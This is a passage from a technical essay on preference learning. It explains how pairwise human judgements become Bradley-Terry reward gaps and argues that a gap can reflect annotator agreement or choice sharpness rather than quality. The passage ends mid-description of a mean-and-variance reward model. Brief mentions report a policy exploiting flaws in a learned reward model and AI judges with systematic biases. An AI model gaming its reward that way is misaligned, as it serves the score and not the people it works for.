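# Reward Gaps in Preference Learning: Better Responses or Wider Agreement?

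## How comparisons become rewards and then a policy

Preference learning trains a language model on judgements about which of its responses is better. A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Developers first train it to predict existing text, which is the longest phase of its training. A likely continuation of a document is often a poor answer to a question, so developers add a second phase, called post-training. Preference learning became the best-known part of that phase under the name reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

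Nobody can write down a formula for a clear explanation or a kind tone. People usually collect comparisons instead because telling a good answer from a bad one is far easier than writing a good one, as Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* explains. Training a model on these comparisons requires turning them into numerical rewards. The reward gap is the difference between two responses' rewards.

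Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) described the classic pipeline, which they used to build OpenAI's InstructGPT, in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. About 40 contractors wrote example answers, and GPT-3 learned to imitate those answers. The contractors then ranked responses from the resulting models, and a second model learned to predict the rankings. Finally, reinforcement learning trained the first model to give responses that the second model scored highly. The three steps used roughly 13,000, 33,000 and 31,000 prompts, respectively.

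### From choices to labels

Suppose the prompt is "Explain to a ten-year-old why the sky is blue." Response A compares sunlight to a crowd of runners in different colors, where the blue ones bump into everything. Response B correctly explains the physics of scattering, including wavelengths. Ten annotators compare the two responses, and nine choose A. A's win rate, p, is the share of choices that go to it, which here is 0.9.

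Preference datasets seldom record how annotators split between two responses. According to Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank (2025), in *Position*, the major public datasets either use a single annotator for each pair or collapse several annotators' choices into one consensus label. If that label is a majority vote, nine-to-one and six-to-four splits in favor of A are both recorded simply as a win for A. Annotators often disagree. Xu and colleagues cite a count that found disagreement in more than 30% of the examples in two datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2. InstructGPT's annotators, whom OpenAI had screened and trained, agreed with one another about 73% of the time.

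Many annotators also report how strongly they prefer the winner. Lambert notes that early work at Anthropic used an eight-point scale from "A is much better" to "B is much better", but that training still reduced each answer to a binary choice. In *Lecture 8* of his course, he says that almost everyone now trains on a chosen response and a rejected one, and keeps any ratings separate. Full rankings are also reduced to binary choices. InstructGPT's annotators ranked four to nine responses at a time, and each ranking was split into 6 to 36 pairs, each with a winner and a loser.

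### From labels to rewards

The reward model is usually a language model with its last layer swapped out, so that it reads a prompt and a response and returns one number, the reward r. To connect rewards with choices, developers borrow a formula that the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952. For rewards r₁ and r₂, the Bradley-Terry model assumes that the first response wins with probability

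p = σ(r₁ − r₂) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂)),

where σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. Equal rewards give a win rate of one half. As r₁ pulls ahead, p climbs towards 1 without reaching it.

Training then consists of making the recorded choices as probable as possible. For each pair the loss is

loss = −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected).

When the two rewards are equal, the loss is 0.69. It falls to about 0.11 when the chosen response leads by 2.20, and rises to about 2.30 when it trails by the same amount. As the chosen reward minus the rejected reward grows from zero to 2.20 and then 4.60, the magnitude of the loss's gradient with respect to that gap falls from 0.5 to 0.1 and then 0.01. Training therefore responds mostly to pairs that the model still orders wrongly or barely separates.

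A little calculus shows where this process comes to rest. Imagine many annotators judging the same pair, with a share p of them choosing A. Writing d for the reward gap, the average loss is −p log σ(d) − (1 − p) log σ(−d), and its slope is σ(d) − p. The slope is zero exactly when σ(d) = p, which rearranges to

d = log(p / (1 − p)).

The quantity on the right is the log-odds of A being chosen. Ouyang and colleagues read the reward difference in just this way. Some values:

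| Win rate p | Odds | Reward gap |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 to 1 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 1.5 to 1 | 0.41 |
| 0.9 | 9 to 1 | 2.20 |
| 0.99 | 99 to 1 | 4.60 |

The sky example should therefore end up with a gap of 2.20. The nine-point rise in win rate from 0.90 to 0.99 adds more to the gap than the forty-point rise from 0.5 to 0.9.

In a preference dataset, each response is typically compared with only one other response, once. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) contrasts this with Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard that also uses the formula. There, 130 language models met in more than 1.7 million comparisons, an average of over 26,000 each, which is plenty for estimating 130 scores. A pair with a single label has an observed win rate of 1, so the loss on that pair alone keeps falling however large the gap becomes. The gap stays a sensible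 size because the network must use the same parameters to score thousands of similar pairs, some of which went the other way. When this constraint weakens, the model can overfit. InstructGPT's reward model did so within a single pass when its developers shuffled all the pairs together, and they had to process every comparison from one ranking as a unit. The win rate behind a trained reward gap is therefore a prediction generalized from other prompts and responses, rather than a count of votes on that pair.

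Majority voting changes which win rate the model predicts. If each annotator independently chooses A with probability 0.6 and the dataset records the majority of three, the recorded label favors A 65% of the time, and the corresponding reward gap is 0.61 instead of 0.41. At an individual win rate of 0.9, the majority picks A about 97% of the time, and the gap grows from 2.20 to 3.55. The gaps grow even though the responses and the annotators' opinions stay the same, and larger panels widen them further.

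The formula also does not specify where the randomness in people's choices comes from. In one derivation, which Sun and colleagues spell out, every response has a fixed true value, each annotator adds a personal bias, and the difference between the biases on two responses follows a standard logistic distribution for every prompt and every pair. The randomness in p then comes from which annotator is drawn. But the same formula follows if the values people assign are stable and the randomness enters when they choose, and we cannot distinguish these two explanations using a dataset of single labels.

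The data determine only the differences in reward between responses to the same prompt. Adding 5 to the reward of every response to the sky prompt leaves the gaps unchanged, so the predicted choices and the loss also stay the same. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) state formally in *Direct Preference Optimization* that two reward functions imply identical preferences if they differ by an amount that depends only on the prompt. A reward of 3 for a poem and 1 for a tax answer therefore does not mean the poem is the better response. Developers pick a zero point by convention, and InstructGPT's developers shifted the scores so that the contractors' example answers averaged zero.

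### From rewards to a policy

The model that produces responses is called the policy, written π. Its training starts from a reference policy, π_ref, usually the model that has already learned to imitate example answers. The aim is high reward without straying too far from that starting point:

maximize over π: E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref).

Here x is a prompt, y is a response produced by the policy, and E is the average over both. The second term is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is the average, over the policy's own responses, of log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)). It is zero when the two models behave identically and grows as the policy puts its probability on responses that the reference policy would rarely give. The KL penalty β sets how strongly this divergence counts against the reward. A reward model is reliable only on text similar to its training data. Without this penalty, a policy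 optimized for the reward model's score would soon produce text unlike that data, or collapse onto a few high-scoring answers. InstructGPT's developers applied the penalty token by token and optimized the full objective with PPO, an algorithm that samples responses, scores them and makes the better-scoring ones more probable.

The size of a reward gap matters here, as well as its direction. A response that leads by 4.60 justifies a larger departure from the reference policy than one that leads by 0.41, because the objective trades reward against divergence at a fixed rate.

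Rafailov and colleagues found a way to skip the separate reward model. The objective above has a known best solution, in which each response's probability rises exponentially with its reward, and they turned that solution around. If a policy is the best one for some reward, then the reward must be

r(x, y) = β log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) + a term that depends on x alone.

The extra term would be very expensive to compute, but it is the same for both responses and cancels in the gap. What remains is a Bradley-Terry loss written entirely in the policy's own probabilities. For a pair in which the annotator chose A over B, direct preference optimization, or DPO, minimizes

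−log σ( β log[π(A|x) / π_ref(A|x)] − β log[π(B|x) / π_ref(B|x)] ).

The implicit reward of a response is β log(π / π_ref), or β times the log of the ratio between its probability under the policy and its probability under the reference policy. With β at 0.1, a policy that doubles the reference probability of A and halves that of B has an implicit reward gap of 0.1 × log 4, or 0.14, which corresponds to a predicted win rate of about 53% for A. To fit a pair that annotators decide nine to one, the probabilities must move much further. The gap can still be read as log-odds, and a DPO-trained model has reward gaps even though nobody trained a reward model.

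### How much of this is still in use

Developers use learned reward models less than they did in 2022, and in altered forms. Where a program can check an answer, by running tests on code or comparing a result with the known solution, developers now mostly prefer that check. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning in post-training, advises making a task checkable if possible, because a policy can exploit flaws in a learned reward model. It reserves learned reward models for work such as open-ended helpfulness, which no program can verify. Developers can also use a rubric, a list of explicit criteria that an AI judge scores one by one. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) treats rubrics as a third kind of reward, alongside human feedback and checkable answers.

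Developers now rely less on the single-number reward model, even for open-ended tasks. The Chinese developer DeepSeek dropped it. For tasks that are hard to verify, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a "generative" reward model, in which the language model itself reasons about a response under a rubric and then scores it, with only a small set of human annotations. NVIDIA also switched to generative reward models but kept the comparisons. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) cites evidence that generative reward models generalize better than Bradley-Terry ones, and NVIDIA trained its own largely on human preference datasets. For *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), it added recently collected human preferences and finished post-training with a stage of RLHF alone. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), released in October, uses checkable rewards and RLHF side by side, and gets its conversational skill from a specialist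 model trained mainly by RLHF, again with new preference data.

Other developers use the older methods without collecting new human judgments. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open post-training recipe, includes an RLHF stage in which an off-the-shelf open reward model scores every response. The Allen Institute for AI trained its open model Olmo 3 with DPO before training it on checkable rewards. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that in 125,000 of the DPO pairs, a large model wrote the chosen response and a much smaller one wrote the rejected response, while in another 125,000 a GPT model acted as judge. No person or model judged the first group, but the loss still treats each label as a choice and fits log-odds to it. *Olmo 3* (2025) reports that a high contrast between the two responses was critical to the gains from this stage.

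Checkable rewards and reward-model scores are hard to combine because a checkable reward is often 1 or 0, while reward-model scores can range much more widely. In experiments that mixed them, *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) divided the reward model's scores by 20 to bring the scales closer. If those scores came from a Bradley-Terry loss, a gap of 2.20, which represents nine-to-one odds, would become 0.11 in the policy's training and could no longer be read as log-odds.

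Outsiders know little about the strongest closed models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 lists "preference selection" among the jobs of its crowd workers, but does not describe what the selections train. Lambert says the balance between human and AI preference data in the latest models is unknown. It seems safe to say that comparisons still shape how models write and converse, and that the Bradley-Terry loss is still used in DPO and in open reward models. That loss is no longer the only way to turn a judgement into a reward.

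With that loss, a reward model that scores A 2.20 above B, as in the sky example, has learned at best that people would choose A about nine times in ten. The policy's training then treats those 2.20 units as an amount of improvement that justifies a corresponding departure from the reference policy. But the loss includes no annotator judgments of how much better A is. This leaves open whether a large reward gap means the model has learned that one response is much better, or only that people would readily agree on which one to pick.

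## Why the same reward gap can have different causes

Suppose a single annotator judges the two explanations of the blue sky many times over, forgetting each judgement before she makes the next. She thinks A is better than B by some amount, the quality gap Δu. She sometimes skims or misreads, so she won't choose A every time, but she will choose it more often the larger Δu is. The usual way to write this is

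p = σ(κΔu),

where κ, the choice sharpness, measures how reliably a given quality gap turns into a choice. Training fits the reward gap to the log-odds of p. Taking log-odds undoes σ, which leaves

reward gap = κΔu.

Her choices therefore determine only the product of κ and Δu. The gap is 2.20 if A is slightly better but the difference is obvious (Δu = 0.5, κ = 4.39), and also if A is much better but the difference is hard to see (Δu = 5, κ = 0.439). She picks A nine times in ten in both cases, so no number of further judgements of the same pair would tell us which one applies.

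### The scale problem in choice models

Economists and market researchers faced this problem long before anyone trained a language model on comparisons. They estimate how much travelers care about time or price from the trips they choose, and they call κ the scale. Bierlaire shows in *Choice with multiple alternatives* that the scale multiplies every coefficient in the model, so analysts can estimate only the product of the scale and each coefficient. They usually set the scale to 1. He adds that the scale still exists even though nobody can estimate it, which matters when applying the model in a particular setting. SAS's *The BCHOICE Procedure*, a manual page for statistical software, describes this problem alongside the arbitrary zero point of utilities and cites chapter 2 of Kenneth Train's 2009 textbook for both.

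Work on reward models follows the same convention. In *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026) start with a noise scale that divides every difference in utility, then set it to 1 for simplicity. Sun and colleagues absorb the noise scale into the utilities.

This does no harm if κ is the same for every pair. All the gaps are then too large or too small by the same factor, and doubling every reward has the same effect on the trained policy as halving the KL penalty β, which developers tune anyway.

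Comparing reward gaps can mislead when κ varies. *How Indecisiveness in Choice Behaviour affects the Magnitude of Parameter Estimates* describes this problem in marketing. A coefficient can be large because people like a product or because they chose decisively, so a marketer who compares two groups of customers may report a difference in taste where the groups differ only in decisiveness. The paper notes that the problem disappears if nobody compares groups. Preference learning does not avoid it, because one policy, with one β, is trained on gaps from thousands of unrelated prompts.

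An experiment in the same paper shows that κ can vary even in a simple task. One subject looked at two colored boxes on a screen and clicked the redder one. Over 6,100 trials the subject was wrong 9% of the time, and the error rate fell roughly exponentially as the difference in redness grew. But the authors had to control for how red the two colors were overall, because the same difference is easier to see at some intensities than at others. In a further 7,000 trials on harder pairs, the subject chose one of the two positions about 60% of the time, though each position held the redder box equally often. The authors suggest that eye dominance or an easier mouse movement may explain this. A reward model fitted to those clicks without correcting for this bias would give that position a lead of 0.41.

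Judging two essays is harder than judging two boxes, and harder comparisons can make people's choices noisier. *Exploring the importance of controlling heteroskedasticity and heterogeneity in health valuation*, on surveys that ask people to choose between states of health, lists task complexity, the number of options and respondents' behavior among the things that can change how noisy choices are. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) simulates annotators with a temperature, which is 1/κ, and notes that doubling it is equivalent to halving every difference in quality. If annotators label a pair correctly 90% of the time, doubling the temperature lowers that to 75%. The reward gap falls from 2.20 to 1.10, though the responses and everyone's opinion of them are unchanged.

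### What changes with many annotators

Preference datasets pool the choices of many people. If annotator i sees a quality gap of Δuᵢ, the win rate is the average of σ(κΔuᵢ) over annotators. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) emphasize in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* that this generally differs from σ(κΔu) evaluated at the average Δu. The reward gap therefore depends on κ, the average Δu, and how opinions are spread.

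| Situation | Quality gaps | κ | Average quality gap | Win rate | Reward gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small, obvious difference | everyone at +0.5 | 4.39 | 0.5 | 0.90 | 2.20 |
| Large difference, hard to judge | everyone at +5 | 0.439 | 5 | 0.90 | 2.20 |
| Strong views, split nine to one | 90% at +6, 10% at −6 | 1 | 4.8 | 0.898 | 2.18 |
| Mild majority, strong minority | 70% at +3, 30% at −10 | 1 | −0.9 | 0.667 | 0.69 |

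In the nine-to-one split, the 90% of annotators at +6 choose A with probability 0.9975, and the 10% at −6 choose it with probability 0.0025. The win rate is 0.9 × 0.9975 + 0.1 × 0.0025, or 0.898, and the reward gap is its log-odds, 2.18. If everyone's preferences were ten times as strong, at +60 and −60, the average quality gap would rise from 4.8 to 48, but the reward gap would rise by only 0.02. Once all the annotators are sure of their own choice, the reward gap is the logarithm of the ratio of annotators who prefer A to those who prefer B. The reward gap follows the average quality gap only when preferences are weak. At +1 and −1, the average is 0.8 and the reward gap is 0.78.

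When a minority has a strong preference, the reward gap can have the opposite sign from the average preference. Suppose the majority of annotators are at +3 and choose A about 95% of the time, while a minority at −10 almost never choose it. A then wins two thirds of the choices and gets the higher reward, even though it is worse for the average annotator. Noisier choices would correct the sign in this case. If κ fell to 0.1, A's win rate would drop to 48% and the gap would become slightly negative. This happens because noise moves all the annotators onto the part of the logistic curve around zero, which is nearly straight, so the win rate there roughly follows the average preference.

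Shirali and colleagues give an example in which changing κ changes which response DPO ranks highest. Half the annotators value three responses at 6, 1 and 4, and the other half value them at 3, 9 and 4. With κ = 1, DPO gives its highest implicit reward to the first response. With κ = 0.5, it favors the second, which has a higher average value. For a single annotator, changing κ can only stretch or shrink the reward gaps, but in a mixed population it can also reorder the responses.

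Shirali and colleagues state that nobody can learn the average reward from anonymous comparisons, and the table's last row shows why for a single pair. If every annotator were at +0.69 instead, A would still win two thirds of the choices, but the average would be +0.69 rather than −0.9.

Knowing who gave which label helps with part of the problem. Suppose each annotator judges the same pair twice. If everyone is at +5 with κ = 0.439, each annotator gives the same answer both times in 82% of cases, compared with 99.5% in the nine-to-one split. We can therefore use repeated judgements to distinguish noise from disagreement, but not to measure how much annotators care. A minority at −10 with κ = 1 would give the same labels as a minority at −1 with κ = 10, who care only slightly but always notice the difference. But in the second case the average quality gap is +1.8, so the majority's choice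 is right. Shirali and colleagues avoid this difficulty by giving all annotators the same κ.

Choice modelers disagree about whether these causes can be separated. In *The Generalized Multinomial Logit Model*, Fiebig and colleagues present a model that allows some people to choose more randomly than others, as well as to have different tastes, and test it on ten data sets. Hess and Rose, in *Can scale and coefficient heterogeneity be separated in random coefficients models?*, reply that such models fit better because their distributions are more flexible, and that choices alone cannot show how much of the variation is scale. This extends the one-annotator argument to a whole distribution, because whatever distribution of scale and tastes an analyst proposes, the data constrain only the distribution of their product.

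Hess and Rose exempt studies that use outside information. Some of these, including a 1993 paper by Swait and Louviere, tie scale to measurable facts about the respondent or the choice. Others estimate scale from additional measurements. For preference data, such facts might include the length of the responses or how long the annotator has been working. The analyst still has to assume that these facts affect how reliably people choose but not what they value.

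### One set of rewards for every pair

Each row of the table treats a pair of responses on its own. A reward model is more constrained because it gives each response a single score, so A's lead over C must equal A's lead over B plus B's lead over C. The log-odds of real win rates need not add up this way. Wills, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* that the log-odds can fail to add up even when the responses have a consistent order.

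A split population can keep log-odds from adding up. Suppose 90% of annotators value A, B and C at 12, 6 and 0, the other 10% value them at 0, 6 and 12, and κ is 1. A beats B with log-odds of 2.18, and B beats C by the same amount. If the log-odds added, A would beat C with log-odds of 4.35. The actual figure is 2.20, because the 10% almost always choose C, which limits A's win rate to about 90%.

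Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, show that comparison data contain only a win rate for each pair. Minimizing the Bradley-Terry loss finds the rewards whose predicted win rates are closest to these in KL divergence, with each pair weighted by how often it appears in the data. If the three pairs above appear equally often, the best fit gives A a reward 1.62 higher than B's and 3.25 higher than C's. The model then predicts that 96% of people prefer A to C, when 90% do. If the dataset contained only comparisons between A and B, the gap between them would be 2.18. So the gap between two responses also depends on which other comparisons the developers collected.

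Dong and colleagues describe a more extreme case, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each with a win rate of two thirds. Three equal groups of annotators with the orders ABC, BCA and CAB would produce these rates. The best-fitting rewards are all equal, so every gap is zero even though two thirds of annotators agree on each pair. We would normally read a gap of zero as "no difference". Wills and colleagues show that a larger network leaves this error unchanged, and Dong and colleagues find that richer features can increase it, because a model that distinguishes more responses encounters more conflicts of this kind.

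A gap can also arise without any annotator. Pukdee and colleagues prove that the Bradley-Terry model fits exactly when one source writes all the winners and another, independently, writes all the losers. The reward of a response is then the log of the ratio of its probability under the winners' source to its probability under the losers' source. The Olmo 3 pairs that set a large model's response against a small one's come close to this arrangement. If the large model is nine times as likely as the small one to write A, and both are equally likely to write B, the target reward gap is ln 9, or about 2.20. Some of that ninefold ratio may come from the large model's better answers, and the rest comes from the phrasing it favors.

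### Spelling mistakes and medical mistakes

The confound matters because the obvious differences between responses are not always the important ones. Whitfill and Slocum (2025) give a simple example in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*. In one pair, the responses are identical except that one contains an obvious spelling error. In a second pair, one response gives accurate health information and the other gives dangerously wrong medical advice. Annotators choose the better response close to 100% of the time in both pairs, so a Bradley-Terry model assigns the two improvements equal importance.

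Win rates of 99% and 99.99% are both close to 100%, but their log-odds are 4.60 and 9.21, so the medical pair might get twice the gap of the spelling correction if we measured the win rates precisely enough. That would take many judgements per pair. Most pairs get only one, and even after 300, a pair with a true win rate of 99% has a 5% chance of showing no dissent. It is also unclear why the extra precision would favor the medical pair. The few people who choose the misspelled response have probably clicked the wrong button, which happens on medical questions too. If the annotators know little medicine, the spelling correction might well get the larger gap.

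Whitfill and Slocum also prove a general result (Theorem 4.1) that no algorithm can always find a developer's favorite model in a feasible set from labels that record which of two responses to a prompt the developer prefers. Even with any number of error-free labels, every algorithm fails for some combination of feasible set and developer preference. The theorem assumes that the sets of prompts and responses are finite, and that the developer's preference over whole models is complete (any two models can be ranked), transitive, continuous and independent (mixing two models with the same third one does not change their order). These conditions on the preference amount to ranking models by the total, over all prompts, of the expected value of their responses.

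To prove this, suppose such an algorithm exists, and let the feasible set contain two models that differ on only two prompts. Model M gives the correct medical advice but makes the spelling mistake, while model N gives the dangerous advice but spells correctly. Two developers agree on which response is better for every prompt. One values the medical correction at 100 and the spelling correction at 0.2, so she prefers M. The other has the two values reversed, so he prefers N. Their labels are identical, however many pairs they judge, so the algorithm returns the same model to both. That model is the wrong one for one of them, which contradicts the assumption that the algorithm always succeeds.

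It is absurd for a developer to value spelling 500 times as much as medical safety, but the argument would also work with a hospital and a proofreading service. The theorem also covers methods that estimate preference strength with a reward model trained on the same labels, because that estimate is calculated from data that doesn't distinguish the two developers.

The theorem is a worst-case result, though, and it depends heavily on error-free labels. It also involves only one preference, so it doesn't cover disagreement between annotators. If the developers chose with some noise, and κ = 1 on every prompt, the one who values the spelling correction at 0.2 would choose it only 55% of the time, and enough repeated labels would reveal how little she values it. Bradley-Terry training relies on inferring strength of preference from choice rates in this way. The spelling example gives good reason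 to doubt that this works, because people who care little about a typo still reject it nearly every time.

If κ can vary between prompts, repeated labels no longer help, and the proof also holds for win rates. Suppose each developer has κ = 0.05 on the prompt she values at 100 and κ = 25 on the prompt she values at 0.2. The product of κ and the value is 5 in every case, so both developers choose the better response 99.3% of the time on both prompts, but they still want different models.

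Training can lower the loss on some prompts while raising it on others. Whitfill and Slocum followed 100 validation examples through a DPO run. The overall loss fell, but on 27% of the prompts it ended higher than it began. This doesn't show that DPO made the trade-offs badly, because the loss measures fit to the labels and not the value of the answers. As a remedy, Whitfill and Slocum propose asking annotators what they would pay for each improvement.

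### When the gap does measure quality

The case for reading reward gaps as differences in quality assumes that κ is constant across pairs and that annotators are alike. The reward gap is then κΔu with a single κ, so a gap of 4.40 means twice the improvement of a gap of 2.20. Whitfill and Slocum prove that a developer's preference over models fixes the rewards only up to one positive factor, shared by all prompts, and a constant for each prompt. Under these two conditions, Bradley-Terry training therefore recovers everything about the rewards that the developer's preference determines.

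Even then, the size of a gap depends partly on the assumed shape of the noise. Sun and colleagues derive an alternative in which annotators' biases follow a normal distribution rather than a logistic one. Moving from a win rate of 90% to one of 99% multiplies the gap by 2.09 under the logistic assumption and by 1.82 under the normal one. This difference is modest compared with the effect a varying κ can have.

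Sun and colleagues also argue that a reward model need not get the sizes of reward gaps right, because any reward that orders responses correctly will identify the good one. This is true when a system generates several answers to one prompt and keeps the best. But the correct order is not enough when a policy must get worse on one prompt to improve on another, or when outcomes are uncertain. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) considers a choice between an action that is usually good but occasionally catastrophic and one that is reliably mediocre. The order of the three outcomes does not determine which action is better, and a policy that samples its responses faces choices like this all the time.

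Still, win rates carry information about preference strength. The subject in the color experiment made fewer mistakes as the difference grew, and most people would expect annotators to make fewer mistakes when comparing a good summary with a much worse one than with a slightly worse one. Kaufmann and colleagues use agreement between annotators and response times as proxies for preference strength, but warn that both are noisy and confounded. They trust response times mainly within homogeneous groups of comparisons, such as those made by one annotator, and use only the order of the signals within each group.

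That seems the right attitude to reward gaps too. A constant κ is plausible when trained annotators use one clear standard to compare summaries of similar length written by the same model. Such a choice is hard mostly because the two summaries are about equally good. A constant κ is much less plausible for a general-purpose dataset. A typo or a missing list is visible at a glance, but noticing a wrong drug dose or a subtle bug takes expertise, and a question about politics divides people who have all read the answers carefully. Comparing gaps across those prompts means assuming that a given difference in quality has the same effect on votes everywhere, despite differences in annotators' care, expertise and shared values.

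## What the gaps of trained reward models track

In theory, a reward gap shrinks when annotators disagree, and reaches zero when they split evenly. But a trained reward model has to estimate the win rate from the text of the two responses, and its estimate may be poor. Checking this requires pairs judged by several people, with every vote recorded. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) released the individual votes behind two public datasets and used them to test reward models.

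### Where annotators disagree

MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs of responses. Two crowdworkers and two screened experts judged each pair, according to *Whose Gold?* (2026). They could call either response slightly or significantly better, or declare a tie. HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 pairs. Three to five annotators judged each pair, scoring each response separately from 1 to 5. Zhang and colleagues treat a one-point difference between an annotator's two scores as a slight preference and a larger difference as a significant one.

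They count a pair as contested if annotators preferred different responses, unless every preference was slight. By this measure, 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2 are contested. The rule uses only the votes, so it also includes some pairs where an annotator made a mistake. To find out how common that is, they read samples of contested pairs and sorted the causes of disagreement into ten categories. A pair can have several causes, so the columns add up to more than 100%.

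| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Ambiguous prompt | 20% | 22% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Technical level | 10% | 10% |
| Refusal on safety grounds | 16% | 0% |
| Refusal for lack of ability | 4% | 4% |
| One response complies, the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
| Two different refusals | 20% | 0% |
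| Errors in the responses | 14% | 24% |

One user asked the model to pretend to be a PostgreSQL database server. One response described itself as robust and scalable, while the other printed a command prompt and waited for input. Both are fair readings of the request. When asked whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift, the model gave one response of 356 words and another of 53. Zhang and colleagues estimate that factors like these influence more than 75% of the disagreements. Their percentages are rough because they built the categories on 100 contested pairs from each dataset and checked them on 50 more, where their own agreement was only moderate. They also inferred the causes from the responses, not from reasons that annotators gave. Still, mistakes would have to be far more common than these estimates suggest to justify treating disagreement as noise.

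### The gaps on contested pairs

Zhang and colleagues trained Bradley-Terry reward models from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open language model with 8 billion parameters. For each dataset they trained one model on merged majority labels and another on all the labels, with each annotator's vote as a separate example. On held-out pairs, they turned each reward gap into a predicted win rate for whichever response the model scored higher. The averages were:

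| Held-out pairs | MultiPref, merged labels | MultiPref, all labels | HelpSteer2, merged labels | HelpSteer2, all labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody rejected the majority's choice | 0.786 | 0.669 | 0.751 | 0.718 |
| Most annotators called it a tie | 0.663 | 0.580 | 0.673 | 0.631 |
| Contested | 0.798 | 0.663 | 0.722 | 0.678 |
| Contested, with significant preferences on both sides | 0.820 | 0.690 | 0.731 | 0.694 |

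On MultiPref, the merged-label model is as decisive about contested pairs as about agreed ones. The averages correspond to reward gaps of about 1.37 for the 178 contested pairs and 1.30 for the 127 agreed pairs, a difference that means little with so few pairs. On HelpSteer2, the gap is only slightly smaller for contested pairs. In all four columns, the models are more decisive about pairs with significant preferences on both sides than about contested pairs in general.

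The gaps are clearly smaller for ties, so the models capture something about how people voted. The tie figures look high because the prediction is always for the response with the higher score, so it can never fall below 0.5, and random errors in the rewards can only push it up. If the correct gap were zero and the model's error were normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, the average prediction would be 0.68, which is about what the merged-label models predict for ties. Such errors can't explain why contested pairs look like agreed ones, unless the errors are much larger on contested pairs.

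A second test measures whether a small gap identifies a contested pair. The score is the AUROC, the probability that a method ranks a random contested pair as more contested than a random uncontested one, so guessing scores 0.5. The Bradley-Terry models score 0.46 with merged labels and 0.44 with all labels on MultiPref, and 0.48 and 0.49 on HelpSteer2. A small gap therefore does not indicate disagreement.

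This test is partly unfair to the Bradley-Terry model, because even a perfect one would give a gap of zero to both an even split and a unanimous tie. The votes are also a noisy standard. If 90% of people prefer A, about a third of the time at least one of four annotators will still dissent. If 60% prefer A, all four will agree about 16% of the time. No method could score perfectly on these labels, but a useful one should beat guessing.

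AI judges, language models that compare two responses on request, behave much the same way. With a widely used judging prompt, the judge in Zhang and colleagues' test picked a winner in 74% of contested MultiPref pairs and 73% of agreed ones, compared with 43% of ties. On HelpSteer2 the figures were 57%, 65% and 52%. The judge also consistently favored certain kinds of response. When one response complied with a contested request and the other refused, the complying response won 68% of the time and lost 18%. For ambiguous prompts, the judge gave an average of 8.5 out of 10 to answers that covered several readings, and 6.9 to requests for clarification. Training a model to ask for clarification first would therefore lower its score, even if many users preferred being asked.

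*Artificial Hivemind* (2025) reports a related pattern, in which model scores match human scores less closely when people disagree more. For one 70-billion-parameter reward model, the rank correlation with human scores was 0.25 over 500 comparisons and 0.11 over the 65% of them with the most disagreement. Part of this drop may be automatic, because people's average scores probably vary less among disputed comparisons, which would lower any correlation.

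### Why vote shares get lost

Most preference datasets have only one label per pair, so they have no vote shares. The standard release of HelpSteer2 also leaves out the examples with high disagreement, which could teach a model what divides people. *Whose Gold?* notes that datasets that keep every annotator's label are still scarce. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser, 2026) adds that there is often only one comparison per prompt. The model therefore has to infer any split in opinion from other pairs.

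Suppose a dataset contains many pairs of a long answer and a short one. In two thirds of the pairs, the short answer leaves out something important and everyone prefers the long one. In the other third, both answers are complete and people split evenly according to taste. A model that cannot distinguish the two cases minimizes its loss by predicting a win rate of 0.83 for every long answer, which corresponds to a reward gap of 1.61. This prediction matches the average but is wrong for every pair, since the true win rates are 1 and 0.5. To do better, the model has to distinguish incomplete short answers from complete ones based on the text.

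Training on all the labels does not remove this difficulty. It lowered the average prediction on MultiPref from 0.762 to 0.647, but predictions for agreed and contested pairs fell by similar amounts. Their averages were 0.012 apart with merged labels and 0.006 apart with all labels. On HelpSteer2 the difference grew only from 0.029 to 0.040. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) also reports smaller reward gaps after training on vote shares instead of majority labels. The models seem to have learned how often people disagree but not which pairs they disagree on.

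These were 8-billion-parameter models fine-tuned on roughly 10,000 pairs, so the result may not hold for a much larger model trained on far more votes. The Bradley-Terry loss allows a model to predict an even split when the votes are evenly split.

### Predicting a spread of opinion

Zhang and colleagues also trained reward models that predict a range of opinions about each response. Their mean-and-variance model gives each response a mean reward μ and a standard deviation s. An annotator's preference between A and B is then a draw from a normal distribution centered on μ_A − μ_B, which is wider when the two standard deviations are larger. A draw between −0.5 and 0.5 counts as a tie, one between 0.5 and 1.5 as a slight preference for A, and one above 1.5 as a significant preference for A. The same cutoffs with negative signs apply to preferences for B. The area under the curve within each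 label's range is the predicted share of annotators who give that label, and training brings these shares closer to the actual ones.

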